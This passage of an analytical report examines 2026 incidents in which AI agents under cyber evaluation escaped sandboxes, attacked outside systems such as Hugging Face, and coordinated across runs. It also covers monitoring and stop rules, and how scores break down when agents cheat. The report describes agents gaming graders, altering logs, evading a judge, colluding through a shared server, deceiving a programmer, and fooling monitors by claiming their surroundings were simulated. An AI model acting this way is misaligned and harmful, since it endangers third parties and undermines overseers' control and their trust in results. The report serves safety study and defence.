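Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both at once. That cause alone defeats both layers in 0.1 × 0.001 of runs, or 1 in 10,000. Independent double failures add only 0.0009 × 0.0009, or less than 1 in a million. Both layers now fail together about a hundred times as often as they would if all their failures were independent, and 141,006 runs would produce about 14 such failures. A third layer with the same weakness would barely help, so removing the shared cause is worth more than adding another layer.

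The 2026 incidents show how layers of protection can share a cause of failure. In Anthropic's tests, one misunderstanding defeated two layers by leaving the network open and putting a false claim in the prompt. At OpenAI, the package server supplied software but also gave agents a route to the internet and a place where they could leave credentials for one another. OpenAI now argues for overlapping but independent controls, so that an agent would have to get past all of them at the same time.

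Runs in the same environment are not independent, because a connection left open in one is open in all of them. Runs differ only in whether the agent uses it. Irregular puts its incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If agents left an open environment in 1 run out of 10,000, a series of 1,000 runs would still pass without incident about 90% of the time. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the boundary is in place. A single attempt to contact an outside address before the test would reveal an open connection immediately, though it would not find an unknown flaw in a package server.

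### One supplier, several developers

Irregular built the environments in which all of Anthropic's incidents occurred. In August the company told a reporter that the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". It declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

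Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to one scenario, in which the model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Its engineers had invented the company's name and checked that nobody was using it, but they missed a little-known website with that name. The site had weak security, and models from different developers broke into it. OpenAI likewise describes a fictional name that matched a real domain and a connection that was open by mistake.

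This account is incomplete. Anthropic says that its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one depended on a shared name. All three involved the open connection. According to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of using wording that makes several compromises sound like one. Anthropic's evidence gives his criticism some support. Irregular also wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment, yet Google's case from May became public only in September.

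Irregular has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with only about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. It typically has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation of at least several thousand simulations, EconoTimes reports. A faster schedule leaves less time to check each environment, and the same article reports that Lahav cited time pressure as part of the explanation.

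One advantage of a shared supplier is that it can warn its other customers once somebody finds a fault. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about a similar one on 29 July. With separate suppliers, OpenAI might have learned of its own case much later. But the supplier can give such warnings only if it can tell which runs used the faulty setup. A commentary in SC Media, a security trade publication, proposes keeping a dated record of every run, with the version of the environment, its network rules, its targets and the safeguards in force. The supplier would then notify every customer whose runs had used a defective setup, even if the defect was found in someone else's test. Keeping these records seems a modest demand, since software companies routinely do the same for changes to their own services.

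### Realism against isolation

The surest way to keep an agent off the internet is to have no connection, but then testers cannot measure some abilities. In a sealed environment, an agent cannot research a target online, download the latest tools, register accounts or use outside services, all of which a human attacker would do. AISI opened its test to the internet for this reason. Irregular similarly argues that without controlled access, some scenarios become too unlike real attacks to show what a released model could do for a criminal. If a sealed test makes a model look weaker than it is, its developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak.

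An open internet connection puts people at risk who never agreed to take part in the test. It can also spoil the measurement it was supposed to improve, because an agent may find the answer online without showing whether it could have solved the problem itself.

There are several options between the two, and they can be combined.

In a **simulated internet**, the evaluator builds copies of websites, registries and mail services inside the closed network. With a fake copy of PyPI, Claude Mythos 5 could have published its malicious package without harming anyone, and the testers would have learned just as much about its skill. The copies are expensive to build and can cover only a small part of the internet. Building them may also make a model more likely to mistake the real internet for a replica, because that belief becomes more plausible. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long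 time testing whether its connection was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

An **allow-list** lets the agent contact only named outside addresses. It suits tests that need the internet mainly for downloads, which were one of AISI's reasons for opening the connection. But the most useful addresses are also places where people work. GitHub supplies tools, but it is also where AISI's agents tried to deceive a programmer. Allowing downloads and blocking uploads would prevent much of this harm, although a request for a file can itself carry a message. Testers also need to check every address on the list for transitive access.

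The internet's technical standards reserve domain names ending in .test, .example and .invalid. Nobody can register these names, so a fictional company that uses one can't share it with a real company. This is easy to do, but the agent can tell from the name that the company is invented, which is a drawback if the test is meant to look real. An evaluator who needs a convincing name can register one and keep control of it. Irregular instead plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, because people create new websites all the time. That would catch exact matches but help less with near matches, and in one run a model strayed to a different site with a similar name.

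Under an **explicit scope**, the agent keeps its internet access but has written limits, much as a professional security tester does. This is the most realistic and cheapest arrangement, but the evaluator has not yet established that the model will obey the limits. The limits may also lower the score below what the model could achieve for a criminal, who would not impose them.

Anthropic and AISI have both moved towards isolation. Anthropic's guidance sets no internet access as the default for cyber evaluations, with exceptions depending on whether testers can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI now requires an active justification for internet access. Both positions seem right for tests that use thousands of runs, because a rare failure is more likely to occur across that many. An open connection is easier to justify for a few closely watched runs that answer a question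 a sealed test cannot.

### What the testers changed, and whether it works

| Organisation | Changes to the environment | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Virtual machines for high-risk code; separate network controls at the sandbox and at the wider cluster; removal of the package server from the affected research environment; automated attacks on its own defences | No test results for the new design |
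| Anthropic | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber tests; a check of the network before every evaluation; a check that each task has a solution; explicit scope in every prompt | A search of recent internal tests, which found misconfigurations but no broken sandbox |
| AISI | Finer network controls in its cyber ranges; checks that the intended route to a solution works | No results; an audit of past tests is under way |
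| Irregular | Repeated checks of fictional names; clearer agreement with customers about each setup; a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment | No results; its planned white paper was still unpublished in early November |

Some of these entries are plans. OpenAI lists automated security testing under "changes made", for example, but describes the tools as still in development.

The closest thing to a result comes from Anthropic's search of recent tests that ran in its own sandbox software. Anthropic found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox boundary to reach an outside system. It did find that models had used misconfigurations, but without compromising anything outside the sandbox. This is mildly reassuring about the sandboxes Anthropic already had, but it provides little evidence about the new measures, most of which are too recent to have a record.

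Anthropic also asks evaluators to let the model under test attack the sandbox before the evaluation starts. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration. It then tries to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This is probably the most useful of the new checks, because it tests the sandbox against the abilities it has to contain. A short trial can miss a flaw that only one agent in several thousand would find, so Anthropic recommends a long one.

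Proof from experience alone would take a long time. If failures are independent, an evaluator needs about 300,000 consecutive runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. That is more than twice the number of runs in Anthropic's first review. This holds only if the evaluator notices every failure, and Anthropic's first review missed one. The evaluator would also have to restart the count, or nearly so, with each more capable model.

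## Watching a test while it runs, and stopping it

Some agents will get past any set of barriers, so testers also have to notice when this happens and stop the run. In 2026 they were often slow to do so. A team at OpenAI saw warning signs about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. AISI's agents acted against outsiders for up to three days before anyone reacted, and Anthropic found its cases months after they happened.

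### From a signal to a stop

To stop a run in time, testers need a record of what the agent is doing, a detector that picks out the suspicious parts, a person who receives the alert, someone with the authority to halt the test, and a working stop switch.

The transcript is one such record. Network logs show which addresses the agent's machine contacted, and the logs of shared services show who used which credentials. Testers have to keep these records where the agent cannot change them. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring program would accept their cheating. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

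A detector can be a fixed rule, such as an alert on any connection to an outside address, or a model that reads the transcript. Fixed rules are predictable and need little computing power, but a hacking exercise involves a lot of behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere, and a simple rule can't always distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on someone else's system. Testers can also plant decoys that no legitimate task would involve, as Epoch AI did when agents were probing its website. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research systems.

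A monitor's timing matters as much as its accuracy. A blocking monitor checks each action before the harness executes it, so it can prevent the first harmful step. If a monitor only sends alerts, the agent can continue until somebody responds. An offline monitor checks transcripts after the test, so testers can warn victims and fix the environment but cannot prevent the damage.

### OpenAI's alerts, from May to July

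OpenAI has published the most detailed chronology of any of the testers. In late May, one of its internal teams saw an agent using the package server as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July still did not know about the message board at that time. A rule that any unauthorised internet access stops the run and opens a security incident would have alerted them to the problem in May.

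On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many connection points on a network to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. They apparently had not found the administrator account that agents had created on the server the evening before.

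OpenAI does not explain this advice. Staff may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test, which it is. But no exercise called for agents in separate runs to leave one another messages. Nobody had seen any damage yet, so a rule based on damage would not have stopped the run. But the responders already knew that agents were communicating across runs and using a service for something it was not meant to do, which would have been enough to stop the run under a rule based on boundaries. OpenAI now plans to escalate when it sees either kind of behaviour.

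The runs continued for another seven days, until the agents' heavy use brought the server down late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found unauthorised accounts and add-on programs that could run commands, which meant agents had taken administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was working less than six hours after they opened the incident, and the cyber tests restarted on 7 July.

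By then OpenAI knew that agents under test had taken over part of its infrastructure. It had closed the route they used but had not dealt with the behaviour that led them to use it. The responders of 27 June had known about the message board, but this evidently played no part in the decision to restart. On 6 July, within 12 hours of the rebuild, the server logged three failed attempts to reach outside addresses, which were also a warning. A stricter rule for restarting would have required staff to repair the flaw, explain what the agents had been doing, and look for signs that they were still doing it.

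No alert stopped the tests during the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was safe.

The next alert came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, when the security tool detected unusual use of accounts connected with the package server. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Before then, agents read the 956 stored secrets (14:43), took control of the machine beneath their container (15:59) and created a new administrator account (16:48). Pausing the runs half an hour after the alert would have stopped them about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

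The connection with Hugging Face emerged on 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside platform, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after a break-in to its own systems, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running at all.

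Ending all use of the model took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the research model and closely related models, but on 29 July they found one more version still in use. To stop every copy of a model, a developer has to know where each one is running.

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Nobody outside the company has published a comparable review of how it handled the alerts. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, before the alert of 19 July.

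### Fast containment and slow discovery

AISI acted much faster once it had an alert. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity and found the malicious code it had proposed to a real software project. AISI stopped all related tests, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It ended every run within an hour of the alert.

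But the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitor for the evaluation itself, and its general tool reacted to unusual traffic, not to the agent's deception of a programmer. An agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI's responders did well to contain the incident in an hour, but that is little evidence of AISI's ability to detect one.

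Anthropic received no alert about its incidents. It began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and the oldest case it found was about three months old. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had given no indication in its answers that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The company's account largely supports this criticism. Anthropic says that it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but that for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

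In the Mythos 5 run, according to Anthropic, the agent reached the real internet at about action 30 and settled on its plan to upload a malicious package by about action 70. It did not publish a package that real machines installed until about action 1,400. The prompt had said that there was no internet access, so the connection at action 30 was proof that something was wrong. A live monitor with a fixed rule could have raised an alert on that connection without judging what the model intended. That would have left more than 1,300 actions in which to end the run.

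### Searching old transcripts

Without live monitoring, testers have to look for incidents in stored transcripts. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found this set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR.

The second, wider search also covered training environments, the logs of agents working for other agents, and tests unrelated to hacking. Its first stage, the filter for signs of internet access, kept 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. In the second stage, Claude read those transcripts and identified the same four incidents.

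Such a search can be judged by its **recall**, the share of real cases it finds, and its **precision**, the share of its flags that are real cases. Anthropic's original search found three of the four incidents now known, so its recall was at most 75%, and lower if any incidents remain undiscovered. The missed incident also shows that recall depends on which transcripts the search includes, as well as on how good the detector is.

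Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common real cases are among everything searched. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless transcripts that the detector wrongly flags. Then:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Counting each run as one transcript, there were seven real cases among 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The first stage raised this to about one in 1.3 million. If a second-stage reader found all seven but wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, it would produce about 9,200 false alarms, and only about one flag in 1,300 would be real. For half of its flags to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than one harmless transcript in 1.3 million. This is why testers search in stages, starting with a filter that uses little compute and then using more careful readers on what remains.

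Each stage can also miss real cases. If one stage keeps 95% of them and the next recognises 90% of those, the whole search finds about 86%. In Anthropic's search, the filter passed on only transcripts with certain signs of internet access, so the others never reached Claude, whatever else the agent had done.

The second search found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence of good recall. A search that had a one-half probability of catching each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like. A better check would be to hide a few hundred realistic, invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. The people who build the search should not know what the invented incidents contain.

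### Rules for stopping

Since August, OpenAI has had a rule about when to pause an activity, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

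The new rule requires staff to have a reason to continue a test, whereas on 27 June they let the tests continue because they saw no need to stop. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the run if the monitor had classed the alert as severe, which it might not have done for a port sweep.

OpenAI's wording indicates that people make the pause, although Fortune (2026) described it as automatic. The company is working on a system that ends a test if nobody responds to an alert, and it eventually aims to have severe problems trigger a fully autonomous shutdown. It is also developing tools to halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once.

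Pausing a run within an hour can be too slow. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a specially made file to Hugging Face and, 29 minutes later, shared the company's live credentials with other agents. Even if a monitor had detected the upload immediately, staff could have met both of OpenAI's deadlines and still paused the run after the credentials were shared.

Anthropic has therefore added a monitor to its internal evaluations. When the monitor's classifier detects an attempt to escape the environment, or unexpected internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously. The monitor must be given the scope of the exercise and must end the run if the agent goes outside it. AISI is introducing live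 monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions.

Automatic stops make the most sense for events that have no innocent explanation, such as an outside connection from a sealed environment. For less clear signals, frequent false alarms can wear down the people who respond. If a monitor wrongly paged staff for one run in 1,000, a series of 20,000 runs would produce 20 false pages, each with a half-hour deadline and a hard-to-meet standard of proof. Staff may then dismiss real alarms. Anthropic's human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags on its training environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

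OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. The company requires it for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have tools, and for every use of its more capable Astra models with tools. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations from which agents attacked Hugging Face.

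A simpler way to stop some runs is to let the agent end them. Anthropic re-ran its internal research model with a command to abandon the task if the environment had failed, and promised the model that it would not be penalised for quitting for a valid reason. In every run, the model quit within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit, but its harness blocked the command. If the blocked command had alerted staff, they could have ended the run before the agent reached anyone else's machine.

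Warnings to the agent are less dependable. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope directly before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A monitor that finds an agent out of scope should end the run instead of relying on a reminder.

### Would the monitors have caught it?

Both companies have since tested their monitors on transcripts of their own incidents. OpenAI reports that its current monitor of the models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, a second model that checks risky actions in OpenAI's coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

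These results are encouraging, but OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour. A monitor adjusted for a particular incident should catch that incident, but may do worse on an unfamiliar one. Paging someone earlier also helps only if they act on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

Anthropic gives more figures, some unfavourable. It tested several systems on the three incidents it had studied in depth. One was auto mode, a safeguard in its coding product that can block an action before it happens but lets the agent try something else. Another was an offline monitor (a version of Claude that reads transcripts) followed by a further filter.

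| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed: flags on about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the reasoning removed |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught: flags on about 50% of actions during the attack |

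The offline monitor did worst on the incident that worries Anthropic most. It classified the activity as permitted because Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. When the monitor was given only the prompts, the commands and their results, without Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions.

Monitoring should still include the model's reasoning. With the internal research model, the monitor flagged nothing in the prompts, commands or results, and caught the incident only through what the model had written about the harm. One remedy is to run two monitors, one that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, and to investigate if either raises a flag. That would have caught all three incidents in this test, but with more false alarms.

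The number of flags needed to stop a run also matters. The Mythos 5 run had about 1,900 actions, so flagging 1% of them would produce roughly 19 flags. A rule that ends a run at the first flag would have stopped it, but might also stop many harmless runs. For example, Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which protect its public models, flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three incidents, including many before the agent had reached the internet. The test instructions alone were enough to trigger them, so they would have blocked the attacks by blocking the test itself.

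Auto mode's figure for the research model is low for a similar reason. The run looked much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and the safeguard's instructions were not to block the intended activities of such an exercise. A monitor for hacking tests needs information about which targets are allowed, so Anthropic's requirement to give the monitor the test's scope may be more useful than a general classifier. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but doesn't give a detection rate.

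All of these results are self-reported. The developers chose the transcripts, ran the monitors and decided what counted as a catch. They did not publish how often the new monitors flag harmless runs, so an outsider cannot tell whether there would be too many false alarms for staff to handle.

Outside checks have so far been limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report in which Anthropic describes its offline monitoring. The review, done for METR, relied on that report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR's new agreement to investigate the incidents gives it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, so it may be able to test Anthropic's claim that there were only four.

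## Scores when the agent can cheat and the runs are not independent

A run that harms nobody can still produce a misleading score. A correct flag is meant to prove that the agent broke into the target, but an agent that can act on its surroundings may get the flag another way. The score then doesn't measure the skill being tested.

### What a grader accepts

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the test that later led to the Hugging Face attack, tried to close this gap. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a program with a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to use the flaw to run code it should not be able to run, and only such code can reach the flag. A run succeeds if the agent submits the right flag and a second AI agent, the judge, reads the transcript and concludes that the attack used the assigned flaw.

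The judge makes a large difference to the scores. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210, with 120 through the assigned flaw. In the other cases, the agent had usually come across a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit. More rarely, it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched for a new one. Wang and colleagues regard this as an important sign of ability, and they are surely right, since a criminal can use any flaw that works. The 226 may therefore be the better measure of how dangerous the model is, but a defender needs the 157 to judge how serious one particular flaw is.

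Other shortcuts show much less skill. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old transcripts at CAISI, the American government's testing centre, for solution contamination, where the model finds the answer somewhere, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the scoring. Models found solutions to Cybench hacking exercises in online walkthroughs in 0.3% of transcripts. On a programming benchmark, they looked at newer versions of the code (0.1%) or disabled the checks that their work had to pass (0.2%). On CAISI's own set of known software vulnerabilities, they crashed the server with generic attacks instead of exploiting the assigned flaw, and the grader passed this in 4.8% of transcripts. All these rates are lower bounds.

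AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any out-of-scope or forbidden action that a model takes to reach its goal by a shortcut, whether or not it succeeds. Every model AISI checked tried this at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. CAISI's rates are much lower, but because it counted only successful cheating, they don't mean that the models it tested were better behaved. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and suspects that the details of their training matter more.

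OpenAI's investigation supports that suspicion. It found that cheating increased over the training runs behind the research model that did most of the damage in July. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a way into the environment that held the original, copied the code and submitted it. The training process rewarded this as a correct answer, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI has fixed most of the reward hacks it has seen, but it points out that users often want unexpected shortcuts, which makes them hard to separate from cheating in training.

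### Tasks that cannot be solved

If a task has no solution, reward hacking is the only way to score on it. This helps explain why the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved dominated the agents' message board.

The agent that started the main board had one of these hopeless tasks. Its assigned flaw affected output that the program discarded, so an attacker could not exploit it. The agent worked this out, noticed that other agents were using the same package server, and left a message asking them for ideas.

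Nobody knows exactly how many of the tasks are impossible. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate of 30–40% from the benchmark's creators, which would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that OpenAI's models never solved. Both figures could be right if models captured some flags through a flaw other than the assigned one. OpenAI's grader would probably have accepted those flags because, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the judge.

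OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. It had given some agents far more room to reason than its products allow, to measure the most the models could do. A longer run also gives an agent more time to come across the board, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model less scrupulous. It is still a problem for capability evaluations, because testers measure a model's ability best when they let it work for a long time, which is also when it is most likely to respond to an impossible task by looking for other routes.

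According to a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), which summarises AISI's technical report, the institute's misconfigured prompts sometimes gave agents on the harder of the two simulated networks the instructions for the easier one. The system prompt also told these agents not to give up if their first approach failed. That is sensible advice for a hard task, but it encourages an agent with the wrong instructions to keep looking outside the exercise.

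Something similar happened in another AISI hacking test, which a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Unsolvable tasks only partly explain this behavior, since some of AISI's agents went out of scope even when their instructions were correct.

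### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

According to OpenAI, the agents in the attack guessed that Hugging Face might store answers to their tasks and tried to steal them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

The order of events favours Wijk and colleagues' account. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without stealing it. But they had read the paper describing the judge and believed the judge would reject a flag obtained this way. Hundreds of them then worked on ways around the judge, such as replacing the target with an easier one, altering the record of their actions, or interfering with the grading itself. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would contain clues. Many were also confident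 that their own tasks had no genuine solution.

The agents attacked another company largely to get past a judge that OpenAI had apparently not switched on, so they could have gotten a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had generated.

OpenAI's account fits other parts of the story. On 8 July, agents asked one another for public material about the tests on Hugging Face. They later took private data from CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many of its tasks with ExploitGym. Motives also differed between agents. One important coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines hosting the agents' targets. Others joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers. The search for answers probably helped start the agents' interest in Hugging Face, but the effort to understand the scorer better explains why so many of them joined.

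This is somewhat uncertain because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading. They also wrote their report without having seen OpenAI's, so neither report responds to the other.

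The disagreement matters for prevention. If agents are looking for solutions, testers can keep the solutions off the internet and out of the agents' reach. This would have done little to stop agents that already had a way to produce every answer. To address the motive that Wijk and colleagues describe, testers would have to remove impossible tasks and prevent agents from studying or altering the scoring.

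### One model, three time horizons

When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), it detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

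METR had to decide what to do with these runs, and the choice can matter a lot. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the agent succeeds 40% of the time, and its 50% time horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%. If the evaluator discards the cheated runs, the rate is four out of six, or 67%. Both of these rates put the horizon above 20 hours.

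METR published the results under all three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model was no more likely to cheat on tasks it could not solve |
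| Success | Over 270 hours | None given | Cheating shows the same ability as solving the task |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under either of the other rules, it would look far ahead of Opus 4.6.

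Each of these assumptions may be wrong. A model that cheats may still be able to do the work, so the standard rule of counting cheating as failure can make it look weaker than it is. Discarding the runs assumes that cheating is unrelated to difficulty, but a model probably has more reason to cheat on tasks it finds hard. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. All three results also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected. METR therefore does not regard any of them as a robust measurement.

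METR judged the model's risks from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. These conclusions may well be right, but they don't rest on the test METR had set out to run.

The standard rule of counting cheating as failure suits comparisons of how well models do honest work. It is less suitable for tests of dangerous abilities, because it scores evidence of skill as zero. For example, a model that breaks into the scoring system during a hacking test has shown some hacking ability, but the rule counts this as a failure.

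### When runs share information

Evaluators repeat runs to make their estimates more precise. This works only if each run adds new information. When agents share information, a thousand runs can give an estimate no more precise than one from far fewer independent runs.

Suppose there are *n* runs in groups of *m*, and that the results of any two runs in the same group have a correlation of *r*. With *r* = 0, the result of one run gives no information about the others, and with *r* = 1, all the runs in a group succeed or fail together. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and all runs are independent, the variance of the observed success rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. When runs are correlated, each one also varies together with the *m* − 1 others in its group. This multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. The number of independent runs that would give the same precision is therefore:

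effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's message board. If they form a single group, so that *n* = *m* = 1,200, the effective sample size is about 10 when *r* is 0.1 and about 92 when *r* is 0.01. Both values of *r* are only illustrations, since nobody has published a measurement of it.

For an observed success rate of 50%, 1,200 independent runs give a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With an effective sample size of 10, the margin is about 31 points. Adding more agents to the same group barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/*r*. Splitting the 1,200 agents into 120 isolated groups of ten, with the same correlation inside each group, would raise the effective sample size to about 632.

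The formula assumes that every pair of runs in a group is equally correlated, which was hardly true at OpenAI. Some agents with the same task formed teams, so their results probably depended heavily on one another. Agents with different tasks had less to share, apart from general methods for fooling the scorer. But a few agents influenced many others. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator.

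Sharing can also change the success rate, and the formula does not correct for that. An agent that receives a solution from another gets a higher score than it would have earned alone. At OpenAI, sharing probably lowered some scores too. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks but would help the group. A score from such a run does not measure what one agent can do alone, and it does not cleanly measure what a group can do, because OpenAI had not set up the test to measure groups.

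The same problem affects AISI's ten out-of-scope runs, because later agents reused what an earlier one had left on GitHub. A confidence interval calculated as if those runs were independent would be too narrow.

### Removing unsolvable tasks

The best proof that a task is solvable is a working solution. Evaluators can easily provide one for an exercise they built themselves, but it is harder for a task based on flaws in real software. Wang and colleagues do not have a working attack for every ExploitGym task, because writing one can take an expert a long time. They point out that this has one advantage, since a model cannot have memorised solutions that nobody has written.

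Keeping only the tasks with known solutions would also limit what a developer can learn from the test. Developers want to know whether a new model can do something that no person or earlier model has managed, and the never-solved tasks would show this first. A reasonable compromise would be to run those tasks separately, with a few closely watched agents and stricter isolation. OpenAI instead included them in experiments with tens of thousands of agents.

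A check before the run is not always enough. In Anthropic's earliest incident, the task was solvable until the agent made its own target unreachable. The harness therefore needs to keep checking that the target is reachable during the run, and to end the run if it is not.

### A permitted way to give up

Most tests give an agent no credit for stopping. If success scores 1 and both failure and giving up score 0, an agent that has learned to maximise its score will always continue, because any chance of success raises its expected score. If giving up scores *s*, stopping is better when the chance of success is below *s*. With *s* = 0.05, the agent would abandon a task it had a 3% chance of solving. In a test of dangerous abilities, that 3% may matter, since an attacker can try a hundred times.

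In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 spent an average of about 14 minutes on a task, compared with about 67 for Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found in the transcripts that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that it could not exploit the flaw. It may have been right about some of the tasks, but its lower score partly reflects how readily it gave up, so the score is a poor guide to what it could do with more encouragement.

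Testers can reduce this drawback by distinguishing a broken environment from a hard task. In Anthropic's re-runs, the research model always quit after its target had shut down. That is a broken environment, and the harness can check for that kind of fault automatically. To estimate how much the option to give up lowers the score on hard tasks, evaluators could include some tasks they know to be solvable and count how often the model wrongly declares them impossible.

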